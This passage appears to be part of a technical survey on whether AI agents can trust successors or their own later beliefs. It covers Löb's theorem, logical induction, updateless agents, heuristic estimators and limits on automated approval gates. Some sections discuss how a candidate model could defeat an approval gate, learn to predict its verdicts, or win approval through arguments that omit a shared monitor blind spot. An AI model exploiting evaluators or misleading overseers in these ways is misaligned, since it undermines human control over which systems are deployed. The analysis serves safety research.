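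Another drawback concerns what Pr implies about numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent Pr that obeys the principle assigns all its probability to non-standard models, which are structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on. G illustrates where these extra numbers come from. With probability 0.7, Pr(G) is supposed to be below 0.7 and yet above 0.69, 0.699 and every further bound of this kind. No ordinary number fits that description, but 0.7 minus one over an infinitely large "number" does. Weaver's endless series of κ symbols relied on the same kind of object.

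The principle is a statement about Pr made from outside Pr's own language. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considers an inner version, a single sentence in that language covering all sentences A at once. The post proves that if Pr is coherent and satisfies the outer principle, then it assigns probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the inner one. This rules out the author's hope of starting from a small positive probability and raising it by repeated conditioning. It is also the limitation that matters most for trust. An agent with such beliefs would assign probability 0 to the same claim about an exact copy of itself, so the construction doesn't yet give a parent grounds to trust a successor.

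A commenter on the post wrote that a version with a small margin of error does follow for any single sentence. The commenter also recalled, without the details, a proof by Christiano that no one statement can cover every sentence when the margin is small enough. If that is right, the result resembles Weaver's machine, which could prove that each instance of a claim was provable but could not prove the claim itself.

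Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* instead builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth and gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities. G then doesn't need a single probability, but an agent with only a range may not know which action has the higher expected value.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for systems like these. If □ₐQ means "Pr(Q) is at least 1 − a", then under the counterpart, a system that proves □ₐQ → Q for some a below 1 would also prove Q. In a companion post, *Logic in the language of probability*, he justifies using the notation of ordinary logic, with "has probability 1" in place of "provable".

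Armstrong proposed three derivability conditions as reasonable ones for a system that reasons about its own probabilities:

1. If the system proves A, it proves □ₐA for every a above 0.
2. The system proves □ₐA → □꜀□ₐ₊ᵦA for all b and c above 0.
3. The system proves □ₐ(A → B) → (□ᵦA → □ₐ₊ᵦB).

In condition 2, if A has probability at least 1 − a, then the system can be nearly certain of the slightly weaker claim that A has probability at least 1 − a − b. The margin b can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

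Löb's proof fails because of that margin. Suppose the system proves "if Pr(Q) is at least 0.8, then Q". Following Löb, take a sentence L equivalent to "if Pr(L) is at least 0.9, then Q". The usual steps prove "if Pr(L) is at least 0.91, then Q", and likewise for 0.901 and every other threshold above 0.9. To conclude L itself, the system would need to prove the same statement for exactly 0.9. If the margin b could be zero, it could prove this and the remaining steps would prove Q, so exact self-knowledge would bring the obstacle back. For the same reason, the system must not be able to infer "the error is zero" from "the error is smaller than any margin you name".

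Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem itself. Suppose the system can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. It proves that 0=1 is false, so by condition 1 it proves that "not 0=1" has a probability above 0.9, and so that 0=1 has a probability below 0.1. It can therefore refute "Pr(0=1) is at least 0.8", and a refuted statement implies anything. So it proves "if Pr(0=1) is at least 0.8, then 0=1" without proving 0=1. In effect the system has proved that it doesn't have high confidence in a contradiction, which is a weak form of the consistency statement that PA cannot prove about itself. A system that could do this and also had exact self-knowledge would be inconsistent.

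*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) compares probability with formal theories of truth, where a similar choice arises. A theory with a truth predicate for its own sentences can keep either Necessitation, which allows the step from a proof of A to "A is true", or Factivity, the principle that if "A is true", then A. The theories FS and KF give up Factivity and Necessitation, respectively. For proofs, the counterpart of Necessitation is Löb's condition 1, and that of Factivity is the reflection schema. Necessitation is hard to give up in probability theory because one of the basic axioms assigns probability 1 to every necessary truth.

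The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails, which leaves open some questions that the original theorem settles. Löb's theorem shows that a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to answer the matching question about "this sentence is probably true". The 2013 reflection principle doesn't answer it, because if H is equivalent to "Pr(H) is above 0.7", both Pr(H) = 1 and Pr(H) = 0 satisfy the principle.

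Armstrong's result removes one reason to think that a probabilistic reasoner cannot trust itself, but □ₐQ → Q is an odd thing for such a reasoner to want, because statements with probability 0.9 should turn out false one time in ten. A sensible agent would want a weaker link: if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of 0.9, it should consider that statement about 90% likely now.

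### Agreeing with one's later self

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle linking a person's current beliefs to their future ones, and philosophers have argued about such a link ever since, as *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, states the principle roughly as a requirement that a person's current credence (degree of belief, measured as a probability) in a proposition equal their expected future credence in it. The usual argument for the principle is that a bookmaker could offer someone who violates it a series of bets over time that loses them money whatever happens.

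The principle has apparent counterexamples. Someone about to drink heavily may expect to be confident later that they are fit to drive, but that expectation gives them no reason to be confident now. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine a different objection, which is that the betting argument assumes agents are certain of their own credences. They find that the dispute depends on whether agents who lack that certainty are known to still act reliably on their credences. The same question arises for a language model, whose stated confidence may not match how it then acts.

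Expected agreement is also too weak to count as trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of an agent that now assigns A a probability of 0.5. The agent expects to find out later whether A is true, and then to have credence 0 in A if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence equals its current credence of 0.5, so it satisfies the principle. Yet if it learned that its later credence in A would be 1, it would conclude that A is false.

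### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that satisfies a condition stronger than agreement in expectation. The paper deals with uncertainty about facts that calculation alone could settle, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty, because a coherent reasoner already gives every theorem probability 1.

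In their set-up, a slow process proves theorems one after another. On each day n, the reasoner assigns a probability Prₙ(A) to each sentence A. This probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that works out its day-n trades in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

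The criterion forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose a simple program lists an endless series of theorems, and their prices stay around 60 cents. A trader can buy one share in a theorem, wait for its proof, collect $1, and repeat with a later theorem. It never risks more than about 60 cents, and its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise its prices for the series towards $1, often long before the proofs arrive.

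Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm simulates an economy of traders and searches by brute force for prices at which the traders cannot profit. The argument against computable probabilities does not apply to it because it is coherent only in the limit and makes logical mistakes on any given day. The researchers call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

The inductor also handles the liar sentence. Let Gₙ be equivalent to "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 70 cents". As n grows, the day-n price of Gₙ approaches 70 cents. If it were clearly lower, traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. The rules require each trade to change continuously with the price, so no trader can exploit the exact cut-off. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can compute that day's price and determine whether Gₙ is true.

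A logical inductor built on PA also comes to trust PA, in a limited way. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's day-n probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for stronger consistent theories, so the inductor doesn't need to move to a weaker theory as agents on the descending ladder do. But its probability for the unlimited statement "PA is consistent" doesn't approach 1. *Logical Induction* explains that this statement and its negation are both consistent with PA, and that the limiting probability of any such statement is strictly between 0 and 1.

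### The self-trust theorem

Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a series of sentences, and let f(n) be a day later than n. In the notation used here, the self-trust theorem of *Logical Induction* is:

Eₙ[ 1(Aₙ) · Ind(Pr_f(n)(Aₙ) > p) ] ≳ p · Eₙ[ Ind(Pr_f(n)(Aₙ) > p) ]

- Eₙ is the expected value according to the inductor's beliefs on day n.
- 1(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind is a soft version of "later credence in Aₙ exceeds p". It is 0 up to p, rises in a straight line to 1 over a short interval of width δ, and stays at 1 from there on.
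- ≳ means "is at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

The inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability for that statement exceeding p, is at least about p.

For example, suppose the inductor gives 0.5 to "my later credence in A will exceed 0.9" and expects any such credence to be far enough above 0.9 to be past the interval where Ind is still rising. The expected value on the right is then 0.5, and the theorem requires the inductor to give at least about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to "A is true and my later credence in A will exceed 0.9". Dividing that bound by 0.5 recovers the conditional probability of 0.9.

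The guarantee is a little weaker if some of the probability falls inside the interval. For example, if 0.1 of the 0.5 falls there and Ind averages one half over that part, the expected value of Ind is 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the lower bound drops to about 0.405.

The theorem would be false with a sharp cut-off, as liar sentences again show. Let A be equivalent to "my later credence in A will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that its later credence will be 0.5 or more, it correctly concludes that A is false. If it learns only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns A a credence of roughly 0.5. As with Armstrong's condition 2, a small amount of imprecision makes the self-trust possible.

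The theorem rules out an agent that expects to react perversely to the truth, such as one that gives probability 0.5 to "my later credence in A will exceed 0.9" but 0 to that and A both being true. The theorem requires about 0.45 for the conjunction. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of self-trust, because the inductor never has to prove that high credence implies truth. Self-trust also doesn't lead the inductor to believe everything. It has the same conditional trust for 0=1 as for other sentences, but it gives almost no probability to ever having high credence in 0=1, so this trust doesn't lead it to believe 0=1.

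### How far the guarantee goes

The theorem describes behavior in the limit, so a logical inductor can violate self-trust any finite number of times without contradicting it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how quickly the properties set in are poor. There is therefore no guarantee that a logical inductor's answer to a single question on a given day will show self-trust.

The theorem also needs a series of questions that a program can generate in polynomial time. One example is "Does this program output 17 on input n?" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Computing the answers may take far longer than writing down the questions. A single important question, such as whether a particular candidate model is safe to deploy, belongs to many such series, and the theorem doesn't indicate how soon the inductor will handle any of them well.

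The later credences also have to be the inductor's own, produced by the same algorithm after more days of computation. The theorem doesn't cover a successor with different code, although some tiling theorems build on logical induction. It also doesn't cover trust in an earlier state. A language model that works from a summary it wrote an hour ago relies on a version of itself that had done less thinking, and the theorem gives no reason to defer to that earlier version.

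### What a trained model would have to satisfy

These theorems apply to any sequence of probabilities that meets the trading criterion, which is that no efficient trader can profit without limit from an endless series of questions. They would apply to a language model that met this criterion, but training only adjusts a network to do well on a finite collection of data, and good results on that data do not prove that the model meets the criterion.

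Stating the criterion for a language model requires deciding what the "days" are. They could be amounts of reasoning, so that Prₙ(A) is the probability the model reports for A after n steps of thought. But if the questions keep getting longer, a model with a fixed input limit will eventually be unable to read them without outside tools. The days could instead be successive versions of the model in training. Each update then depends partly on new data and the developers' choices, so the new version may differ from the earlier one given more time to think.

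A less ambitious approach is to test the self-trust inequality directly. Before a model reasons at length, an experimenter could ask it for the probability that its later credence in A will exceed 0.9, and for the probability that this will happen and A will be true. The second answer should be at least about 0.9 times the first. Passing this test would show that the model's beliefs are consistent with each other in this respect, but they could still be wrong. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.99, and expects to go on doing so, can pass. If a program can list an endless series of claims that the theory refutes, a logical inductor cannot remain overconfident about them in this way, because traders would make money by betting against them.

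Calibration is a different property. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it assigns 80% probability are true, and similarly for other probabilities. Researchers can measure this on a test set with known answers, but a good result implies much less than the theorems about logical inductors do.

A model can be calibrated without trusting itself, because calibration measures how well its credences match the facts, not how well they match its own later credences. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated. The same model might still predict that long reasoning will make it confident of the wrong answer, like the agent that reacts perversely.

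A reasoner can also cheat on calibration. *Logical Induction* notes that if its 80% predictions come true too rarely, it can repair its record by assigning 80% to some things it is sure of. Errors can also cancel out without cheating. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to 500 claims about arithmetic, all of them true, and to 500 claims that a piece of code is safe, of which 400 are true. Overall, 90% of the claims are true, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident about safety. No efficient rule can pick out a group of questions on which a logical inductor stays predictably biased in one direction, provided that the theory can settle each question and the frequency of true answers in the group converges.

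That proviso is necessary because even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. *Logical Induction* describes statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can feasibly predict. The right probability for each statement is 0.5. But after a large group of true statements, most of the statements given 0.5 so far have turned out true, and after a larger group of false ones, most have turned out false. A test set whose questions depend on a common hidden fact can mislead in the same way.

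Calibration results can still give people a reason to rely on a model, much as a long record of use gives them a reason to rely on Lean's kernel. If a model's answers after long reasoning were right 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, its next such answer probably deserves similar confidence, as long as the question resembles those in the test. A model that knew its own test results could make the same inference about itself. It would be relying on its record and on the judgement that the new question is similar to the old ones, which is the kind of evidence people use to judge each other's reliability.

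## Trusting a successor by expected value or heuristic argument

Judging a successor by its record instead of by a proof also changes the test an agent applies. The agent in the 2013 paper checked whether it could prove that every action its successor takes will be safe, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) compares how well it expects to do by keeping the current design or changing it.

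Suppose an agent thinks its present design will succeed with probability 0.97 and a proposed rewrite with probability 0.95. It keeps the present design without having proved it safe, so it never needs an instance of □P → P. An agent that acts only on proof couldn't approve either design.

Demski lost interest in the older, Löbian approach to tiling for much the same reason. Replying to a reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that probabilistic results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong, than prove a safety condition for every action. He doesn't name the suspicious solutions, but Weaver's endless κ symbols may be among them.

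The reader had suggested another solution, which was to keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more capable, roughly as developers train most language models. Demski answered that if nobody fully understands the algorithm, we can't rule out that training produces an inner agent with its own views about self-improvement.

Armstrong showed that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoners, but Demski and colleagues point out that he didn't prove that such a reasoner would keep its design. They set out to prove this. They define trust relative to a particular set of possible modifications: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This trust is a preference and doesn't guarantee that the trusted agent's conclusions are true, and an agent with a bad goal would trust a successor that shares the goal.

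### What remains for Löb-like reasoning

Demski still expects such reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents. FairBot's cooperation with its copy depends on the bounded version of Löb's theorem, and Duclaux and colleagues use the same theorem to show that a program called DupocBot cooperates with itself.

Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem here with Payor's lemma, named after the researcher James Payor. The lemma states that if T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The proof is short:

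1. T proves P → (□P → P), which holds for any P.
2. So T proves □P → □(□P → P), by derivability conditions 1 and 2.
3. Together with the assumption, this gives □P → P.
4. By condition 1, T proves □(□P → P).
5. By the assumption again, T proves P.

To apply the lemma to cooperation, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". Each program cooperates if it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. The lemma's assumption then holds, so both programs cooperate.

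The proof doesn't use a self-referring sentence like L or condition 3, which makes it easier to carry over to probabilities. If □A means "A has probability at least 0.9", step 2 needs only the fact that a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, and step 4 needs only that proven statements have high probability. If the system can prove the fact used in step 2 about its own probabilities, the argument works without the small margin that broke Löb's proof in Armstrong's setting.

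### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues' theorem is about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

The standard example involves a perfect predictor that flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands on heads, an agent that considers only what it can still gain refuses to pay. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so if the same agent knew the game was coming, it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. Its decision theory therefore doesn't tile. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

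The later of Dai's two versions, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete table of responses to all possible observations in a single step. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any table that includes self-modification leads to the same behaviour as some table without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust, and because no powerful agent could work out all its responses in advance.

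The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. The main theorem states that, under five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that leaves it unmodified. In words, the assumptions are:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force further self-modification.
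- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as going through the same outward motions and then giving that response anyway.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it needn't know what the rule will select.
- **Faith in the later choice.** The agent expects at least as much from "whatever my rule selects as best" as from the action that really is best by its own estimates.
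- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that looks best in combination with the best earlier action.

### A choice between two roads

Suppose an agent must choose between a north road and a south road this evening. It estimates that going north is worth 60 and going south 80, whatever else it does today. This morning it can either leave itself unchanged or rewire itself so that it must take a particular road.

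1. Rewiring itself to go north is worth 60, and rewiring itself to go south is worth 80. This is fairness, since the rewiring has no costs or benefits beyond the choice it forces.
2. If it leaves itself alone, it will take whichever road its rule selects. This is knowledge of the decision procedure.
3. It expects at least 80 from "whichever road my rule selects". This is faith in the later choice.
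4. So no rewiring is better than leaving itself alone. Rewiring itself to go south may be equally good, which is why the theorem rules out only a strict preference.

Coordination is trivial here because the morning's action doesn't affect the value of either road. Coordination can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other press being red, red is worth 5q dollars and green is worth 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above two thirds. An agent with q that high would press green the first time if it could also rewire itself to press green the second time, since this earns $10 and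 following its own rule earns at most $5. The theorem doesn't cover this agent because the agent violates action coordination.

The faith assumption is harder to accept. Suppose the agent is certain that it will follow its rule, but gives a 10% chance that the rule's calculation will favour the north road. It then expects only 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 from leaving itself alone, so it prefers to rewire itself to go south. To avoid this, the agent has to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say it almost violates the rule that a parent can't foresee its successor's actions.

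An unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, interprets the theorem as also requiring logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The original paper doesn't list this assumption, but it is a natural reading. An omniscient agent would know how its evening calculation comes out, so the 10% doubt could not arise. But it would also know which road it was going to take, and comparing "I go north" with "I go south" makes most sense for an agent that doesn't yet know.

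Faith in the later choice plays roughly the role that the reflection schema played in the older problem. Instead of assuming "if my successor proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G", the parent now has to assume "if my rule selects an action, I can expect as much from it as from the best one". This is still an improvement, because Löb's theorem shows that no consistent theory can contain the whole schema for itself, and nothing comparable rules out the faith assumption. But it isn't obvious that an agent with limited computing power is justified in making that assumption.

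Demski and colleagues describe their results as "mathematical sketches" and acknowledge other weaknesses. The proof uses expectations of expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and the 2013 construction that allows this is not computable. Logical induction is a more realistic starting point, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and an updateless agent would be bound by commitments based on them. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier developed a version of updateless decision theory for this setting, but they did not prove a tiling theorem.

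The theorem also has a severe restriction on self-modification, because it covers a change to only one response, while training a new language model changes its responses to practically every input. Demski and colleagues think they could relax this restriction considerably, but probably not completely, because an agent that learns from experience never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

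### Errors that vanish on average

The unreviewed note is an attempt to avoid assuming omniscience. Its first result limits how much doubts about the later choice can affect the agent's preference for modifying itself. If the faith assumption holds to within an error ε, that preference is at most ε. In the road example, ε is 2, and the agent prefers rewiring by exactly 80 − 78 = 2.

The note then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice every round and learns what each combination of actions is worth. Under the note's conditions, the average error over the first T rounds approaches zero as T grows. Individual errors may continue forever, as long as they become rare. For example, an error of 2 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would be acceptable, because the seven errors in the first million rounds average only 0.000014 per round. This guarantee is of little help if one of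 those seven errors leads the agent to replace the design that was learning.

Some of the conditions are also demanding. One is branch independence, which requires that what the agent does in one situation be no guide to what it does in the other. This is a strange requirement for two decisions made by the same algorithm. The note offers two ways to drop it:

- The agent can settle for situations in which the action it actually takes is the best one whatever it does in the other situation. It will then leave itself alone, but it may miss the best overall result.
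- The agent can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It never has to carry out an irreversible modification, because it can try the forced response without forcing it. But ordinary actions can be irreversible too, and the note concedes that an agent with only one decision to make can't use this method.

Even if the proofs are correct, they cover only an agent that changes one of its own responses and keeps the same learning process. The note leaves open the case of a successor that learns separately, with its own estimates. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski has proposed studying trust between two inductors, one representing human progress and the other AI progress.

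Demski has also revised the treatment of self-modification, an improvement he calls incremental. The original theorem assumes that self-modifying actions form a separate class, have known effects and always work. In his *understanding trust project update* of January 2026, he reports that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, because a real program can damage itself accidentally.

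### Estimates from arguments weaker than proof

An agent that compares expected values needs estimates of things nobody can calculate exactly, such as the probability that a new model will ever disable its own monitoring. Tests supply some of these estimates but may miss rare failures. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose making such estimates from arguments about how a system works that fall short of proof.

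Christiano and colleagues' main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But near 10,000 about one number in nine is prime, so if we treat "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" as independent, about one number in 85 should start a twin pair. Similar estimates for larger numbers suggest that the pairs never run out. These estimates rely on what they call the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as independent until someone points out a connection.

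Such an estimate is open to revision. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in every such pair is even. For twin primes, accounting for the known connections between the two numbers raises the estimate by about 30%.

A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments of this kind and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it has a valid proof, it would always give an estimate and revise it as people add arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good one should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, irrelevant arguments shouldn't change an estimate, and estimates should be consistent with proofs, so if an argument proves a quantity can't be negative, the estimate shouldn't be negative.

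In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their candidate lacks only respect for proofs. It tracks covariances (measures of how far two quantities vary together) and assumes that any covariance it hasn't examined is zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 both for X and Y and for Y and Z. If the candidate hasn't examined the covariance of X and Z, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though the average of a square can't be negative.

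### An estimator that trusts itself

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues ask what it would mean for a heuristic estimator to trust itself. Suppose it receives an argument showing only that there is a second argument that would convince it that X is large. An estimator that trusts itself would raise its estimate of X without seeing the second argument. A language model is in a similar position when its notes record that it found a good argument for P an hour ago but don't include the argument.

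Christiano and colleagues say Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply here. The estimator would treat the existence of a convincing argument as a reason to believe X is large, but other reasons could outweigh it. So it wouldn't have to give high probability to the conditional "if there is a convincing argument that X is large, then X is large". Löb's proof needs a conditional of that form as a fixed premise. In ordinary logic, if you can derive P by supposing □P, you can then assert □P → P outright, but a rule for weighing evidence doesn't allow that last step.

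An estimator with this kind of self-trust could conclude that standard set theory, known as ZFC, is consistent, which ZFC itself can't prove. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and it proves that each finite set of them can be proved consistent in ZFC. It can't get from there to its own consistency, and this gap stopped Weaver's machine. An estimator that accepted the existence of an argument as persuasive could conclude that each finite set is almost surely consistent. Since there are only countably many such sets, it could then conclude that all of them are. It would follow that ZFC is consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. The estimator would withdraw this conclusion if someone later found a contradiction.

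Self-reference still prevents any estimator from guaranteeing that every argument against a true statement has a reply that brings the estimate back to 1. Take a sentence G equivalent to "some argument against G has no such reply". If every argument against G had such a reply, G would be false, and its negation would be a true statement whose estimate goes to 0. Christiano and colleagues know of no similar objection to the weaker requirement that arguments never drive the estimate of a true statement to 0.

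They call this part speculative and advise most readers to skip it. They say nobody can properly investigate a rule for self-trust without a much clearer picture of the estimator that would use it. The argument that such an estimator could escape Löb's theorem is therefore based on a description of what it might do, whereas the self-trust theorem for logical inductors is at least about an algorithm that exists.

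An estimator that worked would also lack a protection that proofs provide. A valid proof from true axioms has a true conclusion, whoever presents it. Christiano and colleagues expect that even a good estimator's estimates will sometimes become less accurate when it receives a valid argument. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of a new model's harmful actions. Without further information, the estimator would treat their misses as independent and estimate that one harmful action in 10,000 gets past both. If the monitors have the same blind spot, the true figure could be as high as one in 100. A party seeking approval for the new model could give the estimator many sound arguments about the monitors but omit the one about the blind spot. If a model helped build its successor, that model might be the one supplying the arguments.

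## What no automated approval gate can guarantee

Something has to accept or reject the new model, no matter who supplies the arguments. An approval gate is a procedure that does this for any candidate and always finishes. It could be a test suite, a proof checker, a network trained to score behaviour, or a language model acting as reviewer.

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness, but a different judge can sometimes supply the missing proof, as Lean does for a system based on PA. The results in this section concern a different question, whether any gate can give the right verdict on every candidate. The basic limit holds however strong the gate's logic is and whoever built it, so an outside judge that is also a computer program doesn't remove it.

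### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a program. The program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A candidate q is an improvement on the current program p if q has the higher score. The gate receives the code of both programs and must approve or reject q. It is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves every improvement.

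No gate is both. To see why, take any gate and let p be a program that always outputs 0. Then write q as follows:

1. Run the gate on p and on q itself.
2. If the gate approves q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. The gate always finishes, so q does too, and there are two cases.

- The gate approves q. Then q outputs 0 and scores no better than p, so the gate has approved something that isn't an improvement. It is not sound.
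- The gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and scores better than p, so the gate has missed a real improvement. It is not complete.

The argument also applies to a better gate, because someone could write a new q that runs that gate. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this result is close to Rice's theorem, from 1953, which covers properties of what a program computes, such as "outputs 1 on input 0". Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no program that always halts can correctly decide which programs have it. The new proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, which resembles a model learning to exploit its evaluator.

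The limit also applies if the gate doesn't have to judge every candidate and only has to pick one improvement from a list, if the list contains any. Suppose the list consists of one program q and endless copies of p, where q outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't. If the gate picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it picks a copy of p or nothing, it has missed an improvement, q.

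### Coin flips, secrecy and human reviewers

Moser and colleagues show that letting a gate flip coins doesn't remove the limit, even though q can't know in advance how the coins will land. No gate that always finishes can approve each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every other candidate with probability at most 1/3. If such a gate flipped ten coins, an ordinary program could run it on all 1,024 possible sequences and approve the candidate whenever at least half of them led to approval. That program would be a perfect gate without any coins, which the first proof rules out.

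The same argument works for any fixed error rate below one half, not just 1/3. So no gate can be reliably better than a coin toss on every candidate, although it could still be right about nearly all the candidates it checks.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes an attack harder, because whoever writes q needs either that code or a good prediction of the gate's verdicts. But secrecy doesn't make the gate sound and complete. The program q exists whether or not anyone can find it, and a developer could in principle write it by accident. The protection also tends to weaken over time, because a system that proposes many updates learns which ones the gate approved and can use this record to predict later verdicts.

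The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because it isn't a computable procedure in the required sense. Human reviewers might therefore do better, but the theorems give no reason to think that they do. A candidate that could predict a reviewer's decision could behave badly after approval, much as it could with an automated gate.

### What the worst case leaves open

The theorem shows that every gate fails on some candidate. It doesn't establish how common such candidates are, or whether any real training process would produce one. Whether a gate errs on one candidate in a billion or on half of them, it is not both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues state that their results don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted settings.

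Programmers already rely on imperfect gates. Many programming languages have a type checker, which rejects any program in which it can't rule out certain kinds of error. It rejects some programs that would have run without those errors, but programmers can usually rewrite them in a form that the checker accepts. To do the same, developers of language models would need to restrict updates to a form that is easy to judge, and nobody has found such a form for ordinary changes to a network's weights.

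The proof also requires programs that can run for an unlimited time. A language model that writes at most a few thousand tokens always stops, so running it shows what it does with a given prompt. A model can run without a fixed limit when it can execute code, use tools or work on a task with no fixed end. Many current agents do all of these, though always on machines with practical limits.

### Fixed budgets and slow decline

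Limits of this kind can restore both guarantees, but they change what is guaranteed. Moser and colleagues fix a number of steps T for running each program, a maximum number of proposals, and a time limit for generating each proposal. The gate runs the current program and then each proposal for up to T steps, and picks the first proposal with a higher score. It always finishes, picks only a proposal that scores higher within T steps, and finds one if the permitted proposals include it.

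The program q is no longer a problem, because it runs out of time before it can output anything and so scores 0. It would have to run the gate to compute the verdict, and the gate takes up to T steps to test each program. The limits can differ between candidates, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

The guarantee now covers only the timed score, which can rise while performance gets worse. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. The gate counts how many the agent solves within the time limit, while the true score counts how many it solves eventually. The first version solves all ten but takes slightly too long on each. Every update makes the agent fast on one more task and makes it fail on another.

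| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update meets the gate's standard, so the gate accepts it. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The example involves no self-reference or attempt to deceive.

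The test also becomes more accurate as the agent gets worse. At the start it misses all ten successes, and at the end the measured and true scores agree. An auditor who looked only at the last version would correctly conclude that the test measures that version well, but would have no sign that an earlier version was twice as good.

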